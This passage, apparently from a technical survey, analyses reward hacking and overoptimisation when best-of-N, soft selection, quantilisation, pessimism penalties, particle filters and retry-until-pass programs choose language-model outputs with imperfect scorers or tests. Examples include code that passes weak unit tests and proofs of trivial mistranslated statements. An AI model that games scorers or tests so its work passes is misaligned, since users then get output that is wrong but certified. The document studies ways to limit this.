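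### The winner's curse

In an auction where bidders must estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value and pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N as subject to the same winner's curse.

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Because quality and error have the same variance, each makes up half of the highest score on average, about 1.8.

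| N | Average top score | Average quality of the chosen output | Average quality of the best output in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In this example, the winning score overstates quality by more and more as more runs are sampled, but quality never falls, so the winner's curse alone is not overoptimisation. A user who takes the winning score at face value will greatly overestimate the output's quality but will still have the best choice that the scores allow.

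A higher winning score is also weak evidence that one scorer is better than another. If the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the top score among 100 outputs rises to 5.6, but the chosen output's quality drops to 1.1.

### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose a scorer gives 999 outputs in 1,000 a score equal to their quality and overrates the remaining one by 10 to 1,000 points, regardless of how good it is. Any overrated output then outscores all the accurately scored ones.

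| N | Chance that the population contains an overrated output | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0 |

At N = 100 this scorer gives better results than the noisy one in the previous table. At N = 10,000 it is no better than a random pick, because the highest-scoring output is the one whose score has the largest error. A test on a few hundred outputs could easily miss the problem.

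*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the same problem can arise in training. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a trained model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a penalty for moving away from it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets quality keep rising. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but an ordinary sample can't rule out rare, enormous ones.

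### Distance from the base model

Best-of-N can return an output only if one of the N runs produced it, so it can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of N. If one base-model output in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, best-of-100 returns such an output at most 1% of the time, even if the scorer gives those outputs the highest scores.

Researchers more often measure the average change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of returned outputs and the base model. For best-of-N,

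$$D_{\text{KL}}\le\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The right-hand side is 1.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000. A value of 3.6 nats corresponds to a typical increase in probability by a factor of 37. Khalaf and colleagues derive the formula as an equality for continuous scores without ties. Beirami and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that for language models in general it is only an upper limit. For example, if 20% of outputs are correct and a perfect verifier gives them all the same score, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, however large N is.

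In an influential early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this divergence to predict when quality would start to fall. They treated one large reward model's scores as true quality, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and selected outputs with the smaller ones. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in quality from best-of-N followed the curve

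$$\text{gain}=d\,(k_1-k_2d),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at $d=k_1/(2k_2)$.

After the peak, the gain declines slowly as N grows. If the peak is at N = 100, the formula gives 86% of the maximum gain at N = 10 and 74% at N = 10,000. The gain disappears only at about 5 million runs. The curve summarises experiments with models and scorers from 2022. Since $k_2$ was positive in all of those experiments, the curve always predicts an eventual decline, but other scorers can behave differently.

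### Four patterns as N grows

Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile $u$, the share of base-model outputs that score lower. Let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$. The highest of N percentiles has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the average quality of the returned output is

$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The scorer affects the result only through the function $r$. More runs always help if quality rises with the score all the way to the top, but a large enough N makes the result worse if the very highest scores belong to bad outputs.

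The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem by Khalaf and colleagues covers selection methods with a strength parameter, such as N in best-of-N. It assumes that true quality is bounded, that a stronger setting shifts probability steadily from lower to higher scores, and that the rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the setting increases with its score. Best-of-N meets the last two conditions. Under these assumptions, average quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. Quality can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or decline steadily, so a decline isn't inevitable despite the theorem's name.

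In the paper's toy example, quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is the output's score percentile as a fraction. Quality reaches its maximum of 1 at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. A single run has an average quality of 0.19. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 runs raises the average to 0.68, but choosing from 100 runs gives only 0.27, and from 1,000 runs 0.03.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because a bounded quality function can produce more than one turning point. Take a scorer for which outputs are correct only between the 60th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N is then correct with probability

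$$0.9^N-0.6^N+1-0.999^N,$$

which is 30% for a single run, 53% at N = 4, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the selection strength.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-N. If $r$ is smooth, integration by parts gives

$$f'(N)=\int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^N\,du.$$

The factor $-\ln u$ is positive, and a larger N moves the weight $u^N$ steadily towards high scores, so $f'$ cannot change sign more often than $r'$ does. The theorem's conclusion follows if quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score increases, as in the toy example. Without knowing the shape of $r$, a user who finds that quality falls between N = 10 and N = 50 cannot conclude that it will keep falling.

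Khalaf and colleagues also identify the pattern from the slope of $r$ at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the highest scores determines what happens at very large N, but the slope at the lowest scores is a poor guide to what happens at small N, because even a single run draws from the whole range of scores. For example, if quality is proportional to $\sqrt u\,(1-u)$, it rises at the lowest scores, yet choosing the higher-scoring of two runs gives an average quality 14% lower than a single run.

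### Limits set by the scorer's average error

Few users know the whole function $r$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive limits from two numbers. The first is $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the base model's outputs. The second, $C^*$, measures how far the base model is from a better distribution that the user would like to match. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the better distribution to its probability under the base model, averaged over outputs drawn from the better distribution. They call it coverage, but it isn't the chance that at least one of N runs is correct. If the base model is correct with probability $p$, and the better distribution keeps only the correct outputs, in their original proportions, $C^*$ is $1/p$.

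They prove that for every selection method and every possible $C^*$ of at least 16, there is a combination of scorer and true quality with the given $\varepsilon^2$ on which the method falls short of the better distribution by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $\tfrac14\sqrt{100\times0.01}$, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scorer that gives every correct output a 0 and judges all the others perfectly has a typical error of just 0.1 ($\varepsilon^2=0.01$), because only 1% of the outputs are correct. More runs cannot reveal this mistake, so the limit holds however much computation the program uses.

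Best-of-N can do much worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large N, there are tasks on which its shortfall is at least of the order of $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose 99% of outputs have a quality of 0.5 and are scored accurately, while the other 1% have a quality of 0 but score slightly above 0.5. The scorer's $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05, yet average quality falls from 0.495 for a single run to 0.45 for best-of-10, 0.18 for best-of-100 and practically zero for best-of-1,000.

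More runs also make it more likely that at least one output is good. The upper bound on best-of-N's shortfall therefore has one term that falls roughly as $C^*/N$ and another that rises as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. The N that balances them grows as $(C^*/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithms. With this N, the bound shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the bound for best-of-N is about ten times larger, ignoring constants.

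The gap largely disappears on tasks where every output is either right or wrong. On these tasks, the better distribution raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor, $1/p$, and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. They expect larger differences where acceptable outputs vary in quality, for example if a grader also checks the proof behind a correct number.

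All these results describe worst cases. A scorer that adds 0.1 to every output's true score has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 but still ranks all outputs perfectly, so the quality of its best-of-N choice never declines as N grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

### Tuning N on labelled outputs

The simplest remedy is to stop at the N where quality peaks. This takes a set of base-model outputs with known true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune converts the scores of such outputs to percentiles and searches for the N at which the slope of average quality is zero:

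$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0.$$

The same labels allow a more direct calculation that also reveals multiple peaks. Sort the $M$ labelled outputs from the lowest score to the highest. In N draws with replacement from this set, output number $i$ has the highest score with probability

$$\left(\frac iM\right)^N-\left(\frac{i-1}M\right)^N.$$

Multiplying each output's quality by this probability and adding the results estimates the average quality of best-of-N, for as many values of N as the user likes.

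The outputs with the highest scores get most of the weight in the estimate. With 1,000 labelled outputs and N = 100, the top ten have 63% of the weight. With N = 1,000, the top one alone has 63%, and the estimate is useless. A user who plans to draw hundreds of runs therefore needs many thousands of scored outputs, but can label mainly those near the top. The percentiles should come from outputs to the same prompt or similar ones, because the best N can differ from prompt to prompt.

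Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the labels. The procedure then finds the N whose selected outputs this second scorer rates highest. If both scorers miss the same flaws, tuning N won't correct them.

They tested the approach with reward models of 44 million parameters, trained to imitate the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, whose scores counted as true quality. The data contained 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With some of the small reward models, quality rose and then fell as N grew. The fall was clearer when a quarter of the training labels were wrong or when the training set was smaller. With others, quality fell from the start, so the best N was 1. In a few cases, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large N. The same kind of scorer can thus produce different curves depending on its training data, which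 is a good reason to measure the curve rather than assume its shape.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N runs and samples one with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores, using the inverse temperature $\beta$ introduced earlier. With a small $\beta$, the user can draw many runs while selecting less strongly than if they always picked the highest-scoring one. Finding the right $\beta$ requires true-quality labels, just as finding the right N does.

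In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and built a scorer that agreed with true quality except near the top, where it reversed the order. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with the best $\beta$ had about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-N once N reached about 50. Quality here means the chance of beating a random summary's reward by at least 10%. They knew the true rewards when they chose $\beta$, so the result shows what soft selection can achieve with good labels, but not how much a user with few labels would gain.

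A softmax of raw scores gives little protection against very large scoring errors. In the earlier example with rare overrated outputs, if $\beta=1$, an output that the scorer overrates by 10 points gets a weight 22,000 times too high. Converting the scores to percentiles first solves this, because the size of an error then no longer matters. With $\beta=10$ on percentiles, selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most about 10, and the overrated outputs are selected only 1% of the time in a large population.

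Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, replaces the fixed N with a random one. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, generates that many runs and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that the winner's percentile is below $x$ is $x\,e^{-\mu(1-x)}$, which gives the density

$$(1+\mu x)\,e^{\mu(x-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson is close to an exponential weighting of percentiles, the distribution that gives the highest average percentile for a given divergence from the base model. At the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. It needs about as many runs as best-of-N, and its setting, $\mu$, is continuous, which makes fine adjustment easier. It doesn't prevent overoptimisation by itself. Setting $\mu$ to 999 leads to about the same mistakes as setting N to 1,000, so the user has to tune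 $\mu$ with HedgeTune or a similar procedure.

Quantilisation limits the damage from overoptimising without any labels. Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a general way to limit optimisation, before language models were in wide use. The program picks a run at random from the top fraction $q$ by score. With $q=0.1$ and 100 runs, it picks one of the ten best. This raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of $1/q$, however many runs the program draws. If 0.1% of the base model's outputs are disastrous, the program with $q=0.1$ returns such an output at most 1% of the time.

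In the example with normally distributed quality and error, quantilisation from the top tenth of a large population gives an average quality of 1.24. Best-of-10, which also makes any output at most 10 times as likely as in a single run, gives 1.09. Best-of-100 gives 1.8, so quantilisation's protection against scorer errors sacrifices quality when those errors are harmless. In the example with enormous errors, quantilisation gives about 1.7 at every large N, while best-of-N falls to 0.

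The user still has to choose $q$ based on how often the base model produces disastrous outputs and how much of an increase is tolerable. If disasters are already common in single runs, limiting them to ten times their base rate provides no protection.

### Pessimism about high scores

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to reach the best possible shortfall. Each output with score $s$ has the weight

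$$w=\max\left\{0,\frac{s-c}{\gamma}\right\}.$$

The user sets $\gamma$, and the program computes the cutoff $c$ that makes the average weight 1. Outputs that score below $c$ are never chosen. Above $c$, the weight rises linearly with the score, much more slowly than an exponential would.

With scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\gamma=0.2$, the cutoff $c$ is 0.27. The first output has 67% of the weight, the next two have 17% each, and the last has none. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 raises the cutoff to 0.4 and gives the first output all the weight. The program estimates $c$ from N runs, then goes through the runs and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

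The maximum score and $\gamma$ together limit how much selection can raise any output's probability, however many runs are made. For a fixed $\gamma$, the guarantee on quality holds for every sufficiently large N. Quality can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. Exponential weights lack this guarantee. Huang and colleagues point out that for some tasks, no choice of $\beta$ achieves the optimal shortfall.

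The ideal $\gamma$ is of the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}$, but users rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C^*$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C^*=100$, the ideal $\gamma$ is about 0.01, which requires hundreds of runs. In practice, users tune $\gamma$ on labelled tasks, as with the other methods, though they can keep the number of runs as high as the budget permits.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from a single run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

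| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the weakest scorer, best-of-N does worse than a single run, and pessimism turns the loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM on Mistral-7B, pessimism reduces the gain by a sixth. The standard errors are about one percentage point for Phi-3-Mini and two for Mistral-7B, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues report its best setting of $\gamma$ but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as pessimism.

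The choice of scorer matters far more than the selection rule. For Mistral-7B, replacing OASST with ArmoRM changes best-of-N's result from −12% to +64%, whereas pessimism with OASST reaches only +4%. Pessimism limits the harm from a bad scorer but cannot make up for the information missing from its scores.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalises all unusual outputs, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their alternative, called caution, lowers the score of each output according to how unfamiliar that output is to the reward model.

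The method adapts a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations. A small network learns from the base model's ordinary outputs to predict the reward model's internal representation of an output. Its prediction error is small for similar outputs and large for unusual ones. The program multiplies the squared error by a constant, subtracts the result from the output's score, and returns the output with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires only prompts and the base model's answers, but choosing the constant requires some quality labels.

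Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the scorer. They trained their network only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it still works on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
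| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Score with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty clearly reduces the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But ignoring the score and returning the output that looks most familiar (middle row) beats using the score alone on all three benchmarks. On two of them, adding the score to the penalty makes the result worse. This suggests that OASST was a poor scorer for these tasks and that familiarity was a better sign of a correct answer. We can learn little from this experiment about how the penalty would affect a good scorer, which might give its highest scores to excellent outputs that are also unusual.

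The very low accuracies outside GSM8K are another reason for caution. In Puri and colleagues' tests, single runs of Llama-3.2-1B solved 26.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with at most 13.6% here for a model three times its size. Differences in prompts, answer formats or grading may explain part of this gap. If so, some of the decline at N = 512 could be due to outputs in the wrong format.

On GSM8K, giving the penalty 80% of the combined weight worked best, with 81.0% accuracy at N = 512. A 20% weight gave 72.5%, barely above the 71.2% for the score alone. A variant that predicted the outputs of a random network, the standard technique for exploration, never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512, so the reward model's own representation seems to matter. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows as $\sqrt{\log N}$, but only in a simplified setting with linear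 rewards and strong assumptions.

The remedies differ in how far they can distort the base model and in what the user has to supply.

| Method | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with tuned N | N times | True quality of many top-scoring outputs |
| Soft best-of-N on percentiles | About $\beta$ times if $\beta$ is large, and never more than N | Labels for choosing $\beta$ |
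| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu+1$ times | Labels for choosing $\mu$ |
| Quantilisation | $1/q$ times | How much extra risk is tolerable |
| InferenceTimePessimism | (maximum score − c)/γ times | The scorer's error and $C^*$, or labels for choosing $\gamma$ |
| Caution penalty | N times | Typical prompts, and labels for choosing the penalty's strength |

### Is sampling safer than search?

Puri and colleagues argue that particle filters are less vulnerable to a reward model's mistakes than search methods such as beam search. Search methods try to find the maximum of a distribution, and a single overrated output can become that maximum. Particle filters instead sample typical outputs, and one overrated output hardly changes which outputs are typical.

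The argument is sound for a single draw with mild weights. Suppose 1% of outputs are worthless but score 1, while all others are acceptable and score 0.5. Drawing one output from a large population, with probability proportional to score, returns a worthless output about 2% of the time. Best-of-32 returns one 28% of the time, and best-of-500 more than 99% of the time. The mild weights limit the damage whatever N is, as quantilisation does.

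But only mild weights give this protection. With sharp weights, such as $e^{10s}$ for an output with score $s$, the weighted draw from a large population returns a worthless output 60% of the time. Sharp weights also favour good outputs more strongly when the scorer is right, so a user has to choose between that benefit and the protection.

Even mild weights can strongly favour the highest-scoring outputs after repeated rounds, because of the double counting described earlier. For example, the worthless outputs might start as 1% of a large population and keep their score of 1, while the others keep their 0.5. If the program resamples by a softmax of the raw scores in each of 20 rounds, the worthless outputs' share rises to 99.6%. Dividing each score by the parent's score keeps the share at 2%.

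A particle filter can also reach flawed outputs that best-of-N would almost never find. Suppose each step of a 20-step solution has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that raises the score. A run with the flaw in every step has a probability of $10^{-20}$, so best-of-32 will almost never produce one. A filter with 32 particles has a 97% chance at each step of finding at least one flawed continuation, which it can copy before the next step. Best-of-N can make a whole output at most N times more likely, while a filter can gain up to a factor of N at every step. This helps filters find rare correct solutions, but it works equally well for rare errors that the scorer rewards.

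Particle filters commonly return the highest-scoring finished particle, which is best-of-N among the survivors. In the example with 1% worthless outputs, a filter that has kept their share at 1% and holds 32 independent particles would return a worthless output 28% of the time, the same as best-of-32. Choosing the final particle by a weighted random draw avoids this but is correct less often when the scorer is good.

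Puri and colleagues' benchmark results don't show whether the filter resists scoring errors better than beam search. Its small lead could also come from more variety in the population, or partly from chance. A direct test would use a scorer known to be unreliable, such as OASST on GSM8K, and increase N for beam search, a filter with a weighted final draw and a filter that returns the top-scoring answer. If Puri and colleagues are right, accuracy should fall least for the filter with the weighted draw. The calculations above suggest that the other filter would lose much of that advantage.

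## Retrying until a check passes

A retry program runs the model until a verifier accepts an output, then returns that output. Any scorer can serve as the verifier once the user sets a cutoff score. Three numbers determine how much to trust the result: $p$, the chance that a run is correct; $t$, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct outputs; and $f$, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

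### The share of accepted answers that are correct

A single run is both correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. Among accepted answers, the share of correct ones is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If each output has probability $p=0.1$ of being correct, 69% of accepted answers are correct, and if $p=0.01$, only 17% are. After a rejection, the program draws from the same distribution, so on a given task an answer accepted on the fortieth try is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Raising the limit on tries only makes the program more likely to return an answer.

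This is the same formula as for a weighted draw from an infinite population, with $t$ and $f$ replacing the average weights of correct and wrong outputs. Retrying without a limit samples from the target distribution exactly, whereas drawing from a finite population only approximates it. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier can accept at most about one in 170 wrong outputs when $p=0.1$, and one in 1,900 when $p=0.01$.

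In statistics, "false positive rate" means $f$, the share of wrong outputs that pass, but some papers on retrying use it for the share of passing outputs that are wrong, which also depends on $p$. In the example with $p=0.01$, the first is 5% and the second is 83%.

### Mixed sets of tasks

When tasks differ in difficulty, the share of wrong answers does grow with the number of tries. An example is a set of 50 easy tasks with $p=0.9$ and 50 hard ones with $p=0.01$, with the verifier unchanged. The retry limit is the maximum number of runs the program may draw per task, so a limit of 1 allows no retries.

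| Retry limit | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 51.8 | 6% |
| 2 | 50.2 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 51.9 | 11.3 | 36.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 27% |
| 50 | 57.7 | 39.9 | 2.3 | 41% |
| None | 58.1 | 41.9 | 0 | 42% |

Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after two tries. After that, the program works almost entirely on hard tasks, where 83% of accepted answers are wrong. Raising the limit from 2 to 50 tries adds 7.5 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. If a benchmark used the same verifier for grading, all of these would count as correct and the score would rise from 55% to 98%.

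A long series of rejections suggests that the task is hard, so the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. A program should store the number of tries along with the answer so that the user can judge how much checking the answer needs.

The order of the tries also matters when the number of runs is limited. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to divide a fixed number of runs among many tasks. The first finishes each task before starting the next, and can use up all the runs on a single task that the model almost never solves. The second, called Reset-and-Discard, gives every unsolved task one try per round and drops a task once an answer passes. With a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics, one round of Reset-and-Discard solved 81% of the problems, while finishing them in turn solved 34% with the same number of runs. On SWE-bench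 Lite, the set of software issues mentioned earlier, Reset-and-Discard took 17 to 36 times fewer runs to solve the same share.

In the mixed example, using 100 runs in one round gives 45.5 correct answers and 2.7 wrong ones. Finishing the tasks in random order gives about a dozen answers, four or five of them wrong. Meir and colleagues prove that working in rounds is the best policy for independent tries whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. Their measure counts correct accepted answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so it gives no reason to stop, and the user still has to decide how many rounds to try before giving up.

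### Unit tests as the verifier

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems from the Codex paper) and MBPP. They used the ordinary tests as the verifier and counted a solution as correct if it also passed the extended test suites. They ran each model at least 200 times per task on HumanEval (1,000 times for one weak model) and 50 times per task on MBPP.

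One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A solution by the model CodeGen-6B also rounded every number down to an integer. It passed the ordinary tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones. A sample of ten false positives also included mishandled edge cases and code too slow for large inputs. Some of these errors are debatable, since the task descriptions often don't specify what should happen with an empty list.

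For weaker models, a larger share of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests was wrong. Across several model families, this share fell almost linearly as single-run accuracy rose. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. They may be right, but the acceptance formula gives the same trend even if every model's mistakes are equally easy to detect, because a weaker model has a lower $p$.

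Retrying therefore cannot always make up for a weaker model. If a strong model's accuracy in a single run is higher than the accuracy of a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot match the strong one with any number of tries. This was true of several of the models tested when compared with GPT-4o. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong.

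To find the best retry limit, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and each wrong answer that passed the check a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They replayed the 200 stored runs per task in 1,000 random orders and averaged the result for every limit up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the calculation included no penalty for extra runs. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was 0, meaning that the model should not attempt the tasks.

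They also fitted a simple model that divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with a chance $p=0.87$ that a single run is correct, and 42% were hard, with $p=0.13$. The tests accepted 25% of wrong solutions. In this model, a single run is correct 56% of the time across all tasks. Retrying without limit until a solution passes raises this to 72%, and the other 28% of answers are wrong solutions that passed the tests.

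When the prompt asked for a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line, wrong solutions that had passed the ordinary tests also followed the instruction less often than correct solutions did. A user who retries until the tests pass, with no other check, may therefore get code that is both less reliable and harder to maintain.

The best limit on the number of tries varied by model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong answers rose steeply with more tries. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best limits were much higher when wrong answers counted for little. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They studied only coding tasks, used tests written by people, and didn't examine how much of the benchmarks the models had seen in training. They also don't know how heavily wrong answers should count in any real use. The models date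 from 2024 or earlier, and current ones solve most of these tasks on the first try, so the measured limits are of little use today. The mechanism remains relevant to any set of tasks on which $p$ varies widely.

### Later accepted answers in mathematics

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Mining or Synthesis?*) found a similar pattern with a newer model and a different verifier. They were studying how to choose training data, so the experiment is not a direct replication. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many tries it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates judged 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language-model judges examined 1,000 from each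 group.

| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 tries | 3–4 tries | 5–8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the one from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician saw each solution, so the study doesn't show how often two would have agreed.

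An answer-matching program rarely accepts a wrong number unless the reference answer is wrong, so most of these cases are presumably right answers with unsound reasoning, which the judges were instructed to count as failures. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama model was asked to find $1/b$, where $b$ is the decimal part of $\sqrt2$. Its solution calculated 2.42, then produced strings of unrelated words, and ended with the correct approximation, 2.414.

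The judges' error counts followed the same trend, but in the hardest group they were at most half the mathematicians' counts. A judge that reviews accepted answers can lower $f$, but its error count would make the procedure look much safer than it is.

### Checking only parts of an answer

For many tasks, no verifier can check the whole output. A program may be able to confirm that a report names the right organ but not that its diagnosis is right. If it accepts every report that names the right organ, $f$ is the share of wrong reports that do so. That could easily be most of them, in which case retrying until the check passes achieves little.

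*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses partial checks to choose among a fixed set of candidate answers instead. Its program lists the claims in 16 candidates and records which candidates assert or deny each claim. Checking one claim then raises the scores of some candidates and lowers those of others. Because checking is limited, the program runs the checks most likely to change the choice. In an idealised case where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right candidate, whereas testing whole candidates takes up to 63 tests.

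The measured gains were small. On four sets of questions about medical images, the method was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, and two of the four 95% intervals included zero. The checks were weak at separating right candidates from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the model's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and its verdicts on whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. Zhang and colleagues also fitted these values on the same questions they used for evaluation, which favours their method.

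On the hardest set, the vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of those none of the 16 candidates was correct. Better checks could have helped with at most the other 627. A program that retries could draw a seventeenth candidate, but with checks this weak it would have little basis for accepting that candidate.

### Proof checkers

If $f=0$, every accepted answer is correct for any $p$ and $t$ above zero. A proof checker comes close to this for formal mathematics, as long as the program also rejects proofs that add new axioms or leave gaps. Retrying is then safe with any limit on the number of tries. A model that finds a proof once in 10,000 tries is slow, but its accepted proofs are as sound as those of a model that succeeds every time.

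The formal statement may still differ from what the user meant. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, $2-3$ equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

Retrying can make such mistakes far more common. Suppose a model translates a problem faithfully 90% of the time and produces an accidentally trivial statement the other 10%. It proves a faithful statement in 1% of tries and a trivial one in 90%. If every try includes a new translation, the probability that a try proves a faithful statement is 0.009, and the probability that it proves a trivial one is 0.09. This means 91% of accepted proofs are of the wrong statement, whatever the retry limit. If the program instead keeps one translation and retries only the proof,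 that share eventually falls to 10%. If a person also checks the translation before the search begins, the share can fall close to zero. The program should therefore retry only the proof, after someone has reviewed the statement.

### Tests that reject correct work

A verifier can also reject correct outputs, which lowers $t$. With a proof checker, this mainly makes the search take longer. The average number of tries is $1/(pt)$ when $f=0$, so rejecting half of all correct proofs doubles it. Stroebl and colleagues consider such false negatives less of a problem for this reason, though they mention that a checker could reject every correct solution the model can produce. More tries don't help if this happens, for instance because checking always exceeds the time limit.

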